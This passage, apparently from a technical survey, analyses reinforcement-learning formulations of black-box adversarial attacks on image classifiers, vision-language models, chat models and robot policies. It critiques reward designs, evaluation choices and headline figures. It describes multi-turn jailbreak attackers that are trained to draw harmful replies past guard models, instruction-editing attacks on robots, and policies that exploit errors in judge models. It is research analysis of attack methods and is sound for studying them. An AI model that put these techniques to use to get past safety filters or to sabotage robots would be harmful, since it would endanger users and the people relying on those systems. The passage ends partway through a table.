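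$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x'_t & \text{if } f(x'_t, y) < f(x_t, y), \\ x_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad R = f(x_t, y) - f(x_{t+1}, y).$$

Each step takes one query, because the attacker already has the scores for the previous image. The episode ends when the classifier misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

The second version, RL Min Norm, has no limit on the distance from $x_0$ and weighs distortion against progress. Let $\Delta f$ be the drop in the log-probability of the true label, and $\Delta\delta$ the drop in distance from $x_0$, which is negative when the image moves further away. The transition keeps a candidate if $c\,\Delta\delta + \Delta f > 0$, so the weight $c$ applies to distortion. The paper's equation for the reward puts it on the other term:

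$$R = c\,\Delta f + \Delta\delta .$$

The transition rule and the reward equation can contradict each other. Suppose a step lowers the true label's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 and moves the image 0.05 further from the original, with $c = 0.1$. The transition rule accepts the step, because $0.251 - 0.005$ is positive. The reward equation gives $0.025 - 0.05 = -0.025$, so it penalises a step the attack has kept. In discussing their results, Domico and colleagues give the reward as $\Delta f + c\,\Delta\delta$, which would be 0.246. They also find that success and distortion both fall as $c$ rises, which fits this second formula. The printed equation is therefore probably an error, but someone who implemented it would train a different attacker.

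The state $s_t$ also omits the original image $x_0$, even though the transition depends on it because both versions measure distance from $x_0$. Two episodes can reach the same $x_t$ from different originals, and the same action may then lead to different images, so the process is not, strictly speaking, Markov in $s_t$. Adding $x_0$ and the number of steps left to the state would fix this without extra queries, since the attacker knows both.

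### An episode in numbers

Suppose the victim initially gives the true label a probability of 0.90, and three accepted changes lower it to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. Domico and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the second reward is multiplied by 0.99 and the third by $0.99^2$.

| Step | Probability of the true label | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
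| 2 | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.554 |
| 3 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.679 |
| Total | 0.90 → 0.20 | 1.504 | 1.485 |

The undiscounted total is $\ln(0.90/0.20) = \ln 4.5$. Every intermediate log-probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[f(x_t,y) - f(x_{t+1},y)\big] = f(x_0,y) - f(x_T,y).$$

Without discounting, a policy that reached 0.20 in one step would earn the same return as one that took 300. A rejected change earns 0, which is no penalty, so the discount factor is the only part of the RL Max Loss reward that penalises queries. It also makes late success less valuable, since a reward at the 255th step is reduced to about 8 per cent of its original value.

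This reward doesn't quite measure what the attacker wants, because it depends only on the true class's probability, while a classifier errs when another class overtakes the true one. If the true class's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 while another class rises to 0.45, the attack has succeeded with a return of $\ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.811$. If it falls to 0.20 and none of the other nine classes exceeds 0.15, the attack has not yet succeeded, but the return is already 1.504. Because success ends the episode, a policy can sometimes get a higher return by delaying it. Trained policies may or may not do this, and discounting works against it.

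*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) avoids this problem by using as its reward the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the true class. This reward is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. It is 0.118 in the first example and −0.288 or lower in the second.

The logarithm also reduces the number of queries. When Krone and colleagues used plain probabilities instead, the average for a small CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 107 queries to 579. A classifier that is 99.9 per cent sure of the right answer hardly changes its probabilities after a small perturbation, but the logarithm of a tiny wrong-class probability can change a lot. A reward based on the true label alone can have the same problem. If that label's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, Domico and colleagues' reward is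 only 0.009. *PatchAttack* (2020), an earlier attack on classifiers, uses $\ln(1-p)$ for a true-label probability $p$, which rises by 2.3 for the same change.

### What training added

Domico and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions with better-than-expected returns more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. After 1,200 updates, they tested the policies on images not used in training. The table compares them with Square Attack, a hand-written method that changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries over successful attacks. Distortion averaged 0.30 for Square Attack and RL Max Loss, and the last column also gives the distortion for RL Min Norm.

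| Victim and images | Square Attack | RL Max Loss | RL Min Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 53%, 335 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155, distortion 0.35 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 61%, 350 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103, distortion 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 31%, 344 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148, distortion 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 48%, 263 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249, distortion 0.36 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 48%, 273 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186, distortion 0.42 |
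| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 29%, 262 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192, distortion 0.18 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 17 percentage points with 31 per cent fewer queries, compares RL Min Norm with Square Attack in the VGG-16 row for SVHN. But the RL Min Norm images had an average distortion of 0.42, 40 per cent more than Square Attack's 0.30, and an attacker who may change an image more should succeed more often. RL Max Loss, which had the same distortion as Square Attack, gained 12 points in that row with 7 per cent fewer queries. Over all six rows, RL Max Loss gained 3 points on average, but it did worse than Square Attack in two rows and needed more queries in two.

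The other two baselines are weaker. HopSkipJump succeeded on 12 to 38 per cent of images, but it uses only the victim's label, so the comparison partly measures how much access to the scores helps.

Training accounts for only part of the final success rates. The largest gain was an average of 13.2 per cent, for RL Max Loss against VGG-16. After training, this attack succeeded on about 62 per cent of the training images, averaged over the two datasets. The untrained policy must therefore have succeeded on roughly 48 to 54 per cent, depending on whether the 13.2 per cent is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. An untrained policy can do this because the transition discards every change that doesn't help, so taking random actions amounts to a random search, much like Square Attack.

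The policy worked about as well on held-out images as on those used in training, with success rates differing by at most 4 points. But the held-out images came from the same datasets and were used against the same victims. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fine-tune a trained policy for a new victim, but leave this for future work.

### From class scores to text

Most of these choices need to change when the victim is a VLM. The scores $Z(x_t)$ are often unavailable, because many services return only a reply $o_t$. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) raises this objection to an earlier reinforcement-learning attack that needed a classifier's confidence values. It tests an attacker under several levels of information, the lowest of which is the predicted label alone.

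Losing the scores does not by itself make the state hidden. If the victim is a fixed function, the image and the prompt determine its scores, and the attacker knows both, at least when the attacker writes the prompt. The attacker can't calculate the scores, but not knowing how a fixed environment will respond is normal in reinforcement learning, and the policy can learn this from experience. A state is hidden if the outcome depends on something that the attacker can't observe and that varies between episodes or changes during one. For a VLM, this could be the operator's system prompt, the preprocessing, the model version, or the memory of a filter that tracks past queries.

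The right model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O$ for how likely each observation is:

$$(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma), \qquad O(o \mid s', a) = \Pr[\text{the attacker sees } o \text{ after action } a \text{ leads to } s'].$$

The policy can no longer depend on the state. It depends instead on the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, or on a summary of it. The ideal summary is the belief $b_t$, the probability of each possible state given the history, which the attacker updates after every query:

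$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

For example, suppose an attacker doesn't know whether a service crops the border off uploaded images, and considers both possibilities equally likely. If it keeps the border, a change there alters the reply with probability 0.3. If it crops the border, the change has no effect, but the reply still differs with probability 0.1 because the victim samples its words. The attacker tries three border changes, sees the same reply each time and undoes them. The belief that the service crops the border is now

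$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.7^3} = \frac{0.729}{1.072} \approx 0.68 ,$$

and after ten such failures it would be 0.93. The image and the latest reply are the same as at the start, but the best next action is different, because the attacker should now leave the border alone. A policy that sees only the current image and reply would keep wasting queries there.

An attacker cannot compute an exact belief over everything unknown about a commercial VLM. In practice, a policy would take the last few attempts and replies as extra input, or use a recurrent network to compress the history into a vector. *CoER* (2026), which studies attacks on tool-using language models through text in tool results, includes the attacker's earlier attempts in the observation. It also notes that, at a fixed interaction budget, feedback can only add to the attack policies available. The best possible policy therefore cannot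 do worse with feedback, but a trained policy may do worse with a long history because it must handle more inputs without more training data.

### Smaller action spaces and noisy transitions

Changing five values at a time is impractical for a large image. A 336 × 336 image has 338,688 values, so an attacker would need about 67,700 queries to change each of them once. The permitted change of 0.05 per value would also exceed the common budget of 8/255, about 0.031. Each action therefore has to cover more of the image, for example by setting one cell of a coarse grid or placing a whole patch. *PatchAttack* uses a policy that places single-colour rectangles one after another, and its reward subtracts a penalty for the area they cover.

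Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, let the policy control an existing attack instead of the image. For HopSkipJump, it sets three numbers: the radius of the random steps, how many of them to use for an estimate, and the size of the jump that follows. They point out that learning to modify the input directly can be intractable even for CIFAR-10. Learning to set three numbers is much easier, but the policy can then find only images that HopSkipJump could reach with some setting.

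The rule that keeps only helpful changes also usually fails when the feedback is text, because most small changes don't alter the reply. The transition then leaves the image unchanged, the reward is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the query. If the attacker instead keeps changes that don't affect the reply, the image can drift away from a different reply as easily as towards one.

When the model samples its replies, one lucky reply can set a stored score that later candidates rarely beat. The attacker can repeat queries to avoid this, but then each step takes more than one query.

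### Rewards that a policy can exploit

When the feedback is text, the attacker needs a score $u(o)$ for the reply to replace the log-probability. This could be the reply's similarity to a target sentence or a judge model's verdict. *AdvNav* (2026), which attacks navigation models, bases its score on the victim's observable behaviour. The reward corresponding to Domico and colleagues' is $u(o_{t+1}) - u(o_t)$. A policy trained on this reward may raise $u$ in ways that do not make the attack more successful.

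Even a reward without a judge can go wrong in this way. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that sees only a classifier's label. For a perturbation $\eta$, it receives $+1/\|\eta\|_\infty$ after a success and $-1/\|\eta\|_\infty$ after a failure. If all perturbations have the same size and a share $p$ of them succeed, the average reward is

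$$\frac{2p - 1}{\|\eta\|_\infty}.$$

A success rate of 90 per cent at size 0.04 gives an average reward of 20. A success rate of 75 per cent at size 0.02 gives 25, so the policy earns more reward with the smaller perturbation, even though it fails more often. Huang and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained one policy on many images. The success rate fell slightly during training while the reward improved. They suggest giving success more weight in the reward.

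Another solution is to leave the size of the distortion out of the reward and limit it in the transition instead. Domico and colleagues tried both arrangements, and training raised success more when the transition enforced the limit. They attribute the difference to the other policy having to learn to limit distortion from the reward alone.

A judge model makes errors, and an attack policy can learn to trigger them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models as graders by giving them replies with no content. GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation in up to 35 per cent of cases, and large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60 to 90 per cent. An attack policy affects the victim's replies indirectly, through the images it chooses. If some images make the victim reply with fragments that the judge accepts, training will favour those images.

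Safety judges may be worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they performed close to chance on replies to adversarial prompts. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimised, which suggests that the optimisation may have been fitting noise in the judge's scores. That study concerns harmful text, where people also disagree about individual cases, and judging whether a reply mentions a truck is easier. Still, an evaluator who uses the same judge for the reward and the final success rate cannot detect this problem. Using a different test for the final images, and having people rate a sample from early and late in training, would show whether a higher score reflects a better attack.

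### Reward at every step or only at the end

The attacker could avoid the stand-in score by giving a reward of 1 for success at the end of the episode and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the average return then equals the attack success rate, to the extent that the success test is accurate. But the policy learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. If an untrained policy succeeds in one episode out of 1,000, and an episode takes 300 queries, the attacker should expect about 300,000 queries before the first nonzero reward. Even then, the attacker can't tell from the reward which of the 300 changes mattered.

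Rewards at every step speed up learning, and if they are differences of one score they hardly alter the aim. By the same cancellation as in the worked episode, they add up to the final score minus the initial one. A small charge $\lambda$ per query brings in the query budget as well:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[u(o_{t+1}) - u(o_t) - \lambda\big] = u(o_T) - u(o_0) - \lambda T .$$

Rewarding the score itself at each step, instead of its change, is a mistake because a policy can then get more reward by prolonging the episode than by succeeding. Holding the similarity at 0.6 for 100 steps would give a total reward of 60, while an attack that succeeded at the fifth step would end the episode with at most 5.

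Rewarding the attacker only at the end of an episode makes more sense when nothing earlier is worth measuring. *SABER* (2026), for instance, attacks robot models, and it takes a whole run to determine whether the robot fails a task that it completes without the attack.

### One image is a search problem

A victim without memory responds only to the current image, so an image that a policy reaches after 200 steps would have had the same chance of success as the first query. For a single image, the best possible result is therefore the solution to the ordinary problem of minimising the loss $F(\delta)$ within the budget. The attack takes 200 steps because the attacker doesn't know that solution and because Domico and colleagues allow only five values to change per step.

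In Krone and colleagues' formulation, the state is the clean image, which the action doesn't change, and each action is an entire perturbation. Each episode ends after one step, the policy doesn't take the state as input, and a new policy is trained for every image. The method is therefore a search that fits a small network to past results and uses it to suggest the next attempt. It competes with Square Attack but doesn't clearly beat it. On CIFAR-10 it needed 107 queries on average, against 147 for Square Attack, but on the larger ImageNet images it needed 239 against 221 for one classifier and 311 against 204 for another.

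Since each attempt leaves the state unchanged, the attacker can also send several at once. With eight perturbations at a time, Krone and colleagues needed 24 rounds instead of 107, although the total number of queries rose to about 190.

Huang and colleagues also use MDP terms for a problem of this kind. In their one-image version the state never changes, and in their many-image version the next image is drawn at random. In both versions, the action earns a reward but doesn't affect the next state, which makes this a bandit problem. If the choice of action may depend on the image, it is a contextual bandit.

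The attack becomes truly sequential when the defender keeps a record of past queries, as in the detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A query can then reveal something useful about the image but also bring the attacker closer to detection, so the order and spacing of queries matter.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the attack as an MDP, assuming that the model always answers, but their defender may respond to a suspicious query with the second most probable class. The attacker can't see the defender's memory or whether a defence exists, so the problem is partially observable. If the defender follows a fixed rule, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and plan over beliefs about the hidden state. If the defender also learns, the problem becomes a game between the two, and a policy trained against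 an earlier version of the defender may no longer work.

| Framing | What an action changes | What the attacker can't see | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static optimisation | Only what the attacker knows about $F$ | The shape of $F$ | One image, victim without memory | Square Attack |
| Bandit | Nothing that affects later rewards | Rewards of untried actions | A perturbation chosen in one go, for one image or many | Krone and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
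| MDP | The current image | How the victim will respond | Many images, changed in small steps | Domico and colleagues |
| POMDP | The current image and perhaps the defender's memory | Part of the state | Hidden filters, prompts or model versions | Tsingenopoulos and colleagues |

Any attack can be written as a POMDP, since simpler framings are special cases of it, but doing so is often pointless and may lead readers to think the attack plans ahead. They can check whether it does by asking if an action changes anything, other than the attacker's own working copy of the image, that later rewards depend on.

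### When experience pays for its training

If the victim has no memory, then, reinforcement learning is justified only by what it learns from many images. This approach isn't entirely new, although Domico and colleagues present it as new and describe earlier reinforcement-learning attacks as optimising each input on its own. In 2022, Huang and colleagues trained one policy on many images, and it then altered new images without further queries, with success rates of about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 60 per cent on CIFAR-100. Krone and colleagues also list two earlier attacks that train an agent first. They regard this as a departure from the usual aim of attacking single images independently with as few queries as possible. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on the attacker, but someone who wants to get one picture past a filter has no use for a policy that needs thousands of pictures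 to train.

If training takes $Q_{\text{train}}$ queries, an ordinary search takes $q_{\text{search}}$ per image and the trained policy takes $q_{\text{policy}}$, the policy saves queries overall only when the number of images $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{Q_{\text{train}}}{q_{\text{search}} - q_{\text{policy}}} .$$

Domico and colleagues report 1,200 policy updates but not how many queries training used. The software library they used collects 2,048 steps per update by default, which would make about 2.5 million queries. In the comparison at equal distortion on VGG-16 and SVHN, the policy saved 18 queries per successful attack, so it would need about 137,000 successes to save as many queries as training used. If it saved 87 queries per success, as in the headline comparison, it would need about 28,000. These figures ignore the additional images on which the policy succeeds, which may matter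 more to an attacker than the saved queries.

Domico and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the training queries over a long period, or could train the policy on a surrogate model. Training on a surrogate keeps those queries out of the victim's logs, but the policy then has to transfer to the victim, and the threat model should list the surrogate as prior knowledge.

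Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack text models in *RL-ATTACK* and state openly that their query counts exclude training. In their tests on language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2 per cent within 20 queries per text. They argue that training queries matter little because they train offline against models that take little compute to run. In these tests, however, they trained against the victim classifier itself, so an attacker without a copy of it would have to send it the training queries too. They also compared three reward designs based on the drop in the victim's confidence and found none consistently better.

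A VLM attacker has strong alternatives to training a policy. With a closely related surrogate, P-BO averaged 13 queries per successful attack on InstructBLIP. Even a perfect policy could save at most 12 of these, so training one with a million queries would reduce the total number of queries only after more than 80,000 successful attacks. Training a policy is more promising when search takes many queries, as in decision-based attacks that send thousands per image, and when the victim model stays the same for long enough.

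An evaluator can test whether learning helped by running the same attack with an untrained policy. The action space, the transition and the query limit stay the same, so any difference in success on held-out images comes from training. Comparing only with another published attack can't show this, because the two attacks also differ in which changes they try and which they keep.

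## When the dialogue or the victim is itself sequential

If the victim has no memory, earlier queries don't affect its response to later ones, which is why attacking a single image is a search problem. However, each of a chatbot's replies depends on the whole conversation so far, and a robot's actions change what its camera sees next. An attacker's early moves against these victims can change what later moves achieve.

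### A conversation as a decision process

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, train a language model to hold conversations that lead another model into harmful replies. Their victims take only text, but the formal setup also fits VLMs. The state $s_t$ is the conversation so far, and the action $a_t$ is the attacker's next message, or utterance. The victim answers with $v_t$, and the next state is the old conversation with both messages added, $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, v_t)$. The transition probability is therefore the probability that the victim gives this reply:

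$$T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \prod_i P_\mu(v_{t,i} \mid s_t,\, a_t,\, v_{t,1}, \dots, v_{t,i-1}),$$

where $P_\mu$ stands for the victim's token probabilities. An attacker who sees only text can't compute this product but can sample from it by sending the message.

The reward comes from a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a text is harmful. If $R$ is the probability it gives to "unsafe", the attacker earns

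$$r_t = R(v_t \mid s_t, a_t) - R(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A message rated 0.1 that draws a reply rated 0.7 earns 0.6, while a message rated 0.8 that draws a reply rated 0.9 earns 0.1. The second term therefore favours messages that a filter would let through.

These rewards add up over the conversation, but the evaluation counts a conversation as successful after a single harmful reply. The policy can therefore receive more reward for several mildly harmful replies than for one clear success.

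Belaire and colleagues split the attacker into two policies because a single reward per message gives little information about which tokens helped. A high-level policy picks a guide, a short text that sets the approach for the next message, and a low-level policy writes the message token by token. To assign credit to a token, they delete it and have the guard rescore the exchange with the victim's reply unchanged. This needs no extra victim queries, but it measures only the token's effect on the guard's score, not how the victim would have responded without it.

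The trained attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 75.2 per cent of requests from the HarmBench benchmark within five turns. The same design without training succeeded on 2.1 per cent, so training accounts for nearly all of its success.

### Whether the victim remembers

Belaire and colleagues test every attack on two versions of each victim. The "myopic" version receives only the latest message, and the "context-aware" version receives the whole conversation. The table gives success rates within five turns, in per cent, for their attack and three older ones.

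| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, latest message | Llama-3.1-8B, whole conversation | GPT-5.4-mini, latest message | GPT-5.4-mini, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | 75.2 | 62.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| WildTeaming | 65.0 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| X-Teaming | 50.5 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| HARM | 10.2 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |

Against a victim that receives only the latest message, five turns amount to five separate attempts. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the attack would succeed in 41 per cent of conversations without any strategy that spans several turns. Deployed chat assistants normally receive the earlier turns as well, so the other columns are more relevant to them.

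Memory usually helped the victim resist, but part of WildTeaming's collapse may come from the test itself, because the researchers pasted all earlier turns into one prompt for methods that don't handle conversations. X-Teaming, designed for several turns, lost much less against Llama. Only the trained attack did better against GPT-5.4-mini with memory than without it, as one would expect if it used earlier turns, though it did worse with memory against Llama.

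### Adding images and searching a tree

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, built a filter for conversations that contain images, and they needed harmful conversations to train it. After each turn, their generator extends the context $c$ with the text $q$, the images $\mathcal{I}$ and the victim's reply $r$:

$$c_t = (c_{t-1},\, q_t,\, \mathcal{I}_t,\, r_t).$$

An attacking VLM chooses each message $q_t$ and its images $\mathcal{I}_t$ based on the previous context $c_{t-1}$, its hidden aim and the latest risk score. The victim replies, and a judge then reads all the replies so far and gives a new score $s_t$ from 1 to 5. This setup corresponds to an MDP, though the paper doesn't call it one. The state is the context with the score, the action is the message with its images, and the transition is again the victim's reply distribution.

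Instead of training a policy, the generator uses Monte Carlo tree search. It picks a promising unfinished conversation, adds a turn, plays on for up to $k$ more turns, and credits the outcome to every turn on the path. The outcome is the judge's last score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$z = \frac{s_{t+k} - 1}{4}.$$

A final score of 4 gives 0.75 regardless of the conversation's length, so the attacker gains nothing by prolonging it. The search needs to return to an earlier turn and try a different continuation. This is possible if the interface takes the full conversation with each request, but not if the service retains a user's abandoned attempts.

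The researchers measured the images' contribution by removing them from the harmful conversations and sending the same text to the victim again. The average score fell by 0.375 points. However, the researchers had selected these conversations for being harmful, so new replies might have scored lower even with the images. Repeating the turns with the images would show how much of the drop comes from this selection.

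The filter, LLaVAShield, labels the user's side and the assistant's side separately. On 330 test conversations, its F1 score was 95.7 per cent for users and 92.2 per cent for assistants. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases found). GPT-5-mini, the best of the other models tested, scored 75.5 and 77.9 per cent. Based on the published rates, LLaVAShield missed 14 of 170 harmful users and raised no false alarms on the other 160.

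The filter raised no false alarms in 160 cases, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 2 per cent, which would be high for a service where few conversations are harmful. The harmful conversations also came from the generator, while 2,000 harmless ones came from an existing dataset, so the filter may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. Its results on VLGuard, an outside benchmark, add to this concern. It found 98.7 per cent of the unsafe inputs, but its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35 per cent of the safe ones. By the same calculation, GPT-5-mini flagged about 2 per cent of the safe inputs.

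### The robot's process and the attacker's

A robot has a decision process of its own. The world is in state $w$, the camera shows $o(w)$, and the robot's policy $\pi$ chooses an action $u$ that changes the world. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to every camera image and can't touch the instruction $\ell$. For a fixed robot policy, the attacker faces the transition

$$\bar P(w' \mid w, \delta) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid o(w)+\delta,\, \ell)\; P(w' \mid w, u).$$

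The attacker's decision process sums out the robot's action because the robot is part of the attacker's environment. The two processes also have different rewards. The robot may receive a reward of 1 for finishing a task, while the attacker may receive 1 when the task fails or for each step on which the robot makes a movement the attacker chose.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an attacker always faces an MDP, called a meta-MDP. The attacker may alter the world's state and the victim's observation, action and reward. The proof splits each time step into four, one for each intervention, and changes the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^{1/4}$ so that a full step is still discounted by $\gamma$. Ordinary planning methods then find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's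 policy, but that size is astronomical when the observations are camera images.

The defender's problem is harder. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that, against a fixed attacker, the victim faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because it no longer sees the true state. McMahan and colleagues show that if the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general.

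Their victim acts on the current observation alone. If a robot model also uses earlier images and actions, the attacker's state has to include these too.

An attacker can do more damage by planning ahead. Suppose it may alter only one of the frames a robot sees. Altering the first frame sends the robot the wrong way with probability 0.9, but the robot recovers four times in five, so the task fails with probability 0.18. Altering a later frame, when the robot is in a doorway, misdirects it with probability 0.5 and leaves no chance to recover, so the task fails with probability 0.5. The attacker should therefore wait, even though the later change is less likely to misdirect the robot.

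### Editing an instruction before the robot moves

In *SABER*, a language model with 3 billion parameters edits the instruction for a vision-language-action model (VLA) before the robot starts to carry it out. The attacker receives the original instruction, information about the task and, optionally, feedback from earlier runs. Its actions are calls to tools that find a place in the text and then change characters, replace words or insert a clause. It can make up to four tool calls and 200 character edits, which is enough to rewrite most one-sentence instructions completely.

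The attacker receives one reward, after the whole run:

$$R = R_O - \lambda P_{\text{stealth}} .$$

$R_O$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the objective. For task failure, it is 1 if the robot succeeds with the original instruction and fails with the edited one. For the other two objectives, it rises with the number of extra steps, or with extra constraint violations such as collisions, excessive force and movements beyond a joint's limit. The penalty $P_{\text{stealth}}$ is meant to measure how visible the edit is, and grows with the number of changed characters and tool calls. A person reading the instruction can't see the tool calls, so part of the penalty measures the attacker's effort instead. Like a reward that depends on perturbation size, a reward with this penalty can favour a weaker attack with smaller edits.

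The robot receives only the finished instruction, so the order of the edits doesn't affect it. Because each edit changes only the attacker's working copy, this attack counts as a search over texts, and the attacker's policy learns to search well across many tasks.

### How the three headline figures are computed

The researchers trained a separate attacker for each objective, using one victim, π0.5. They then tested the attackers on π0.5 and five other VLAs, running each of 12 tasks held back from training five times, for a total of 60 runs per model and objective.

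| Reported result | Average without attack | Average with attack | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success down 20.6% | 93.9% | 73.3% | Difference in percentage points; the relative fall is 21.9% |
| Action sequences 55% longer | 183.7 steps | 282.3 steps | Average of the six models' ratios; the ratio of the averages gives 54% |
| Constraint violations up 33% | 617.8 per run | 822.6 per run | Ratio of the averages; the average of the six ratios gives 34% |

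The result depends much more on which tasks are included than on how they are averaged. Success fell by 48.9 points in the Goal group, by 15.5 in the Long group and by 8.9 in each of the other two. Three Goal tasks therefore produced about 60 per cent of the total drop. Violations rose by 159 per cent in the Goal group and stayed almost the same in the Object group.

*SABER* attributes the difference to how much planning the tasks require. But the edits only have to be valid tool operations and need not preserve the instruction's meaning. The task-failure attack changed 13 characters on average, which is enough to replace the name of an object. If an edit does that, a robot that correctly follows the new instruction fails the original task, and the evaluation counts this as a successful attack.

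The transfer results fit this explanation. Success fell by 16.7 points on π0.5, the model the attacker trained against, and by an average of 21.3 points on five models it had never queried. An attack that exploited peculiarities of π0.5 should do worse on other models, whereas a change in meaning affects every robot that follows instructions. Weaknesses common to all six models would also explain the results. Asking people what each edited instruction means would distinguish between the two explanations.

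The other two figures have similar problems. A robot that fails may keep moving until the simulator stops it, so some of the extra steps may come from failed tasks. A longer run also has more time for violations. Even without an attack there are more than three violations per step, so most of them can't be serious accidents. Violations per step and the length of only the successful runs would be more informative.

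Training made the attack only slightly stronger. GPT-5 mini, using the same tools without training, lowered success on π0.5 by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, a difference of little more than one run in 60. However, the trained attackers needed 55 per cent fewer character edits, averaged over the three objectives.

### One haze pattern for a whole route

*AdvNav* attacks models that follow directions through a building, such as "go past the sofa and stop at the door". It adds the same smooth, haze-like pattern to every camera image on the route. The attacker chooses the pattern before the run and can't change it partway through, so this attack is also a search, and each evaluation of the loss takes an entire run.

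The search combines two scores. One rises when the robot stops further from its goal or takes a less efficient route than in the clean run. The other adds up, over all steps $t$, the probability of the most likely wrong action minus that of the correct one:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_t \big(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{correct}}\big).$$

With this second score, the attacker can measure progress even while the robot still follows the right route. The search tries 10 patterns per round for up to 20 rounds, so it takes up to 200 runs per instruction. Against HAMT, a specialised navigation model, it needed 6.8 rounds on average.

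*AdvNav* caused HAMT to fail on 49.7 per cent of the instructions that HAMT followed correctly without the attack. The corresponding figures for MapGPT, which lets a general VLM choose the route, were 66.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL and 87.3 per cent with GPT-4V. If the VLM samples its replies, some of these failures may be due to chance. A route that fails by chance 2 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent probability of failing at least once in 200 runs. But a search for the best place to put a black patch, with the same query budget, reached only 17.8 per cent with Qwen3-VL and 27.4 per cent with GPT-4V. Chance failures should have raised those figures too, so they probably explain only a minority of the failures under *AdvNav*.

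### A learned stand-in for the victim's value

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that acts at every step. The victims are not VLMs but reinforcement-learning policies that control simulated bodies or play Atari games from images. The attacker uses a generator network to turn each image $x_t$ into a perturbation of at most 8/255 per value, aiming to minimise the victim's total reward over the run.

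The attacker can't differentiate through the victim or the simulator, so it trains a stand-in for the victim's value function. This network, $Q(x'_t, u_t)$, predicts the total future reward after the victim sees the altered image $x'_t$ and takes action $u_t$. Training moves its prediction towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x'_{t+1})}\, Q(x'_{t+1}, u),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. The generator then learns to produce images for which $Q$ is low. (Two equations in the paper have the opposite sign and would train the attacker to help the victim.)

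On a simulated running task, the victim's total reward fell from 859 to 1.6, and on a walking task from 944 to 36. Training the generator took 160,000 simulator steps and 800,000 victim queries, but once trained it needs none. SimBA, a search method that starts afresh on every frame, uses 400 queries per frame, so the generator uses fewer queries in total after 2,000 frames. A learned model of the world supplies many of the training images. Without it, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 simulator steps.

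| Work | State | Action | Reward or score | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | Conversation so far | Next message | Harm of the reply minus harm of the message | Text reply | 5 or 30 turns |
| *LLaVAShield*, generator | Conversation with images, latest score | Text and images | $(s-1)/4$ at the end | Text reply, scored by a judge | A turn limit and a search limit |
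| *SABER* | Instruction, task information, edits so far | Tool call that edits the text | Objective minus visibility penalty, after the run | Success, steps, violations, clean run | 4 tool uses, 200 characters |
| *AdvNav* | None needed; the search stores its best pattern | One pattern for all frames | Worse route, higher probability of wrong actions | Action probabilities, route measures, clean run | 200 runs per instruction |
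| *SEBA* | Current image | Perturbation of that image | Negative of the victim's reward | Actions and true reward | 800,000 victim queries in training, none in use; $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |

### Who could observe all this?

The three attacks on victims that take actions need feedback that a simulator provides automatically. Some of this feedback would be hard to get outside a laboratory.

| Signal | Used by | Who could have it in practice |
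|---|---|---|
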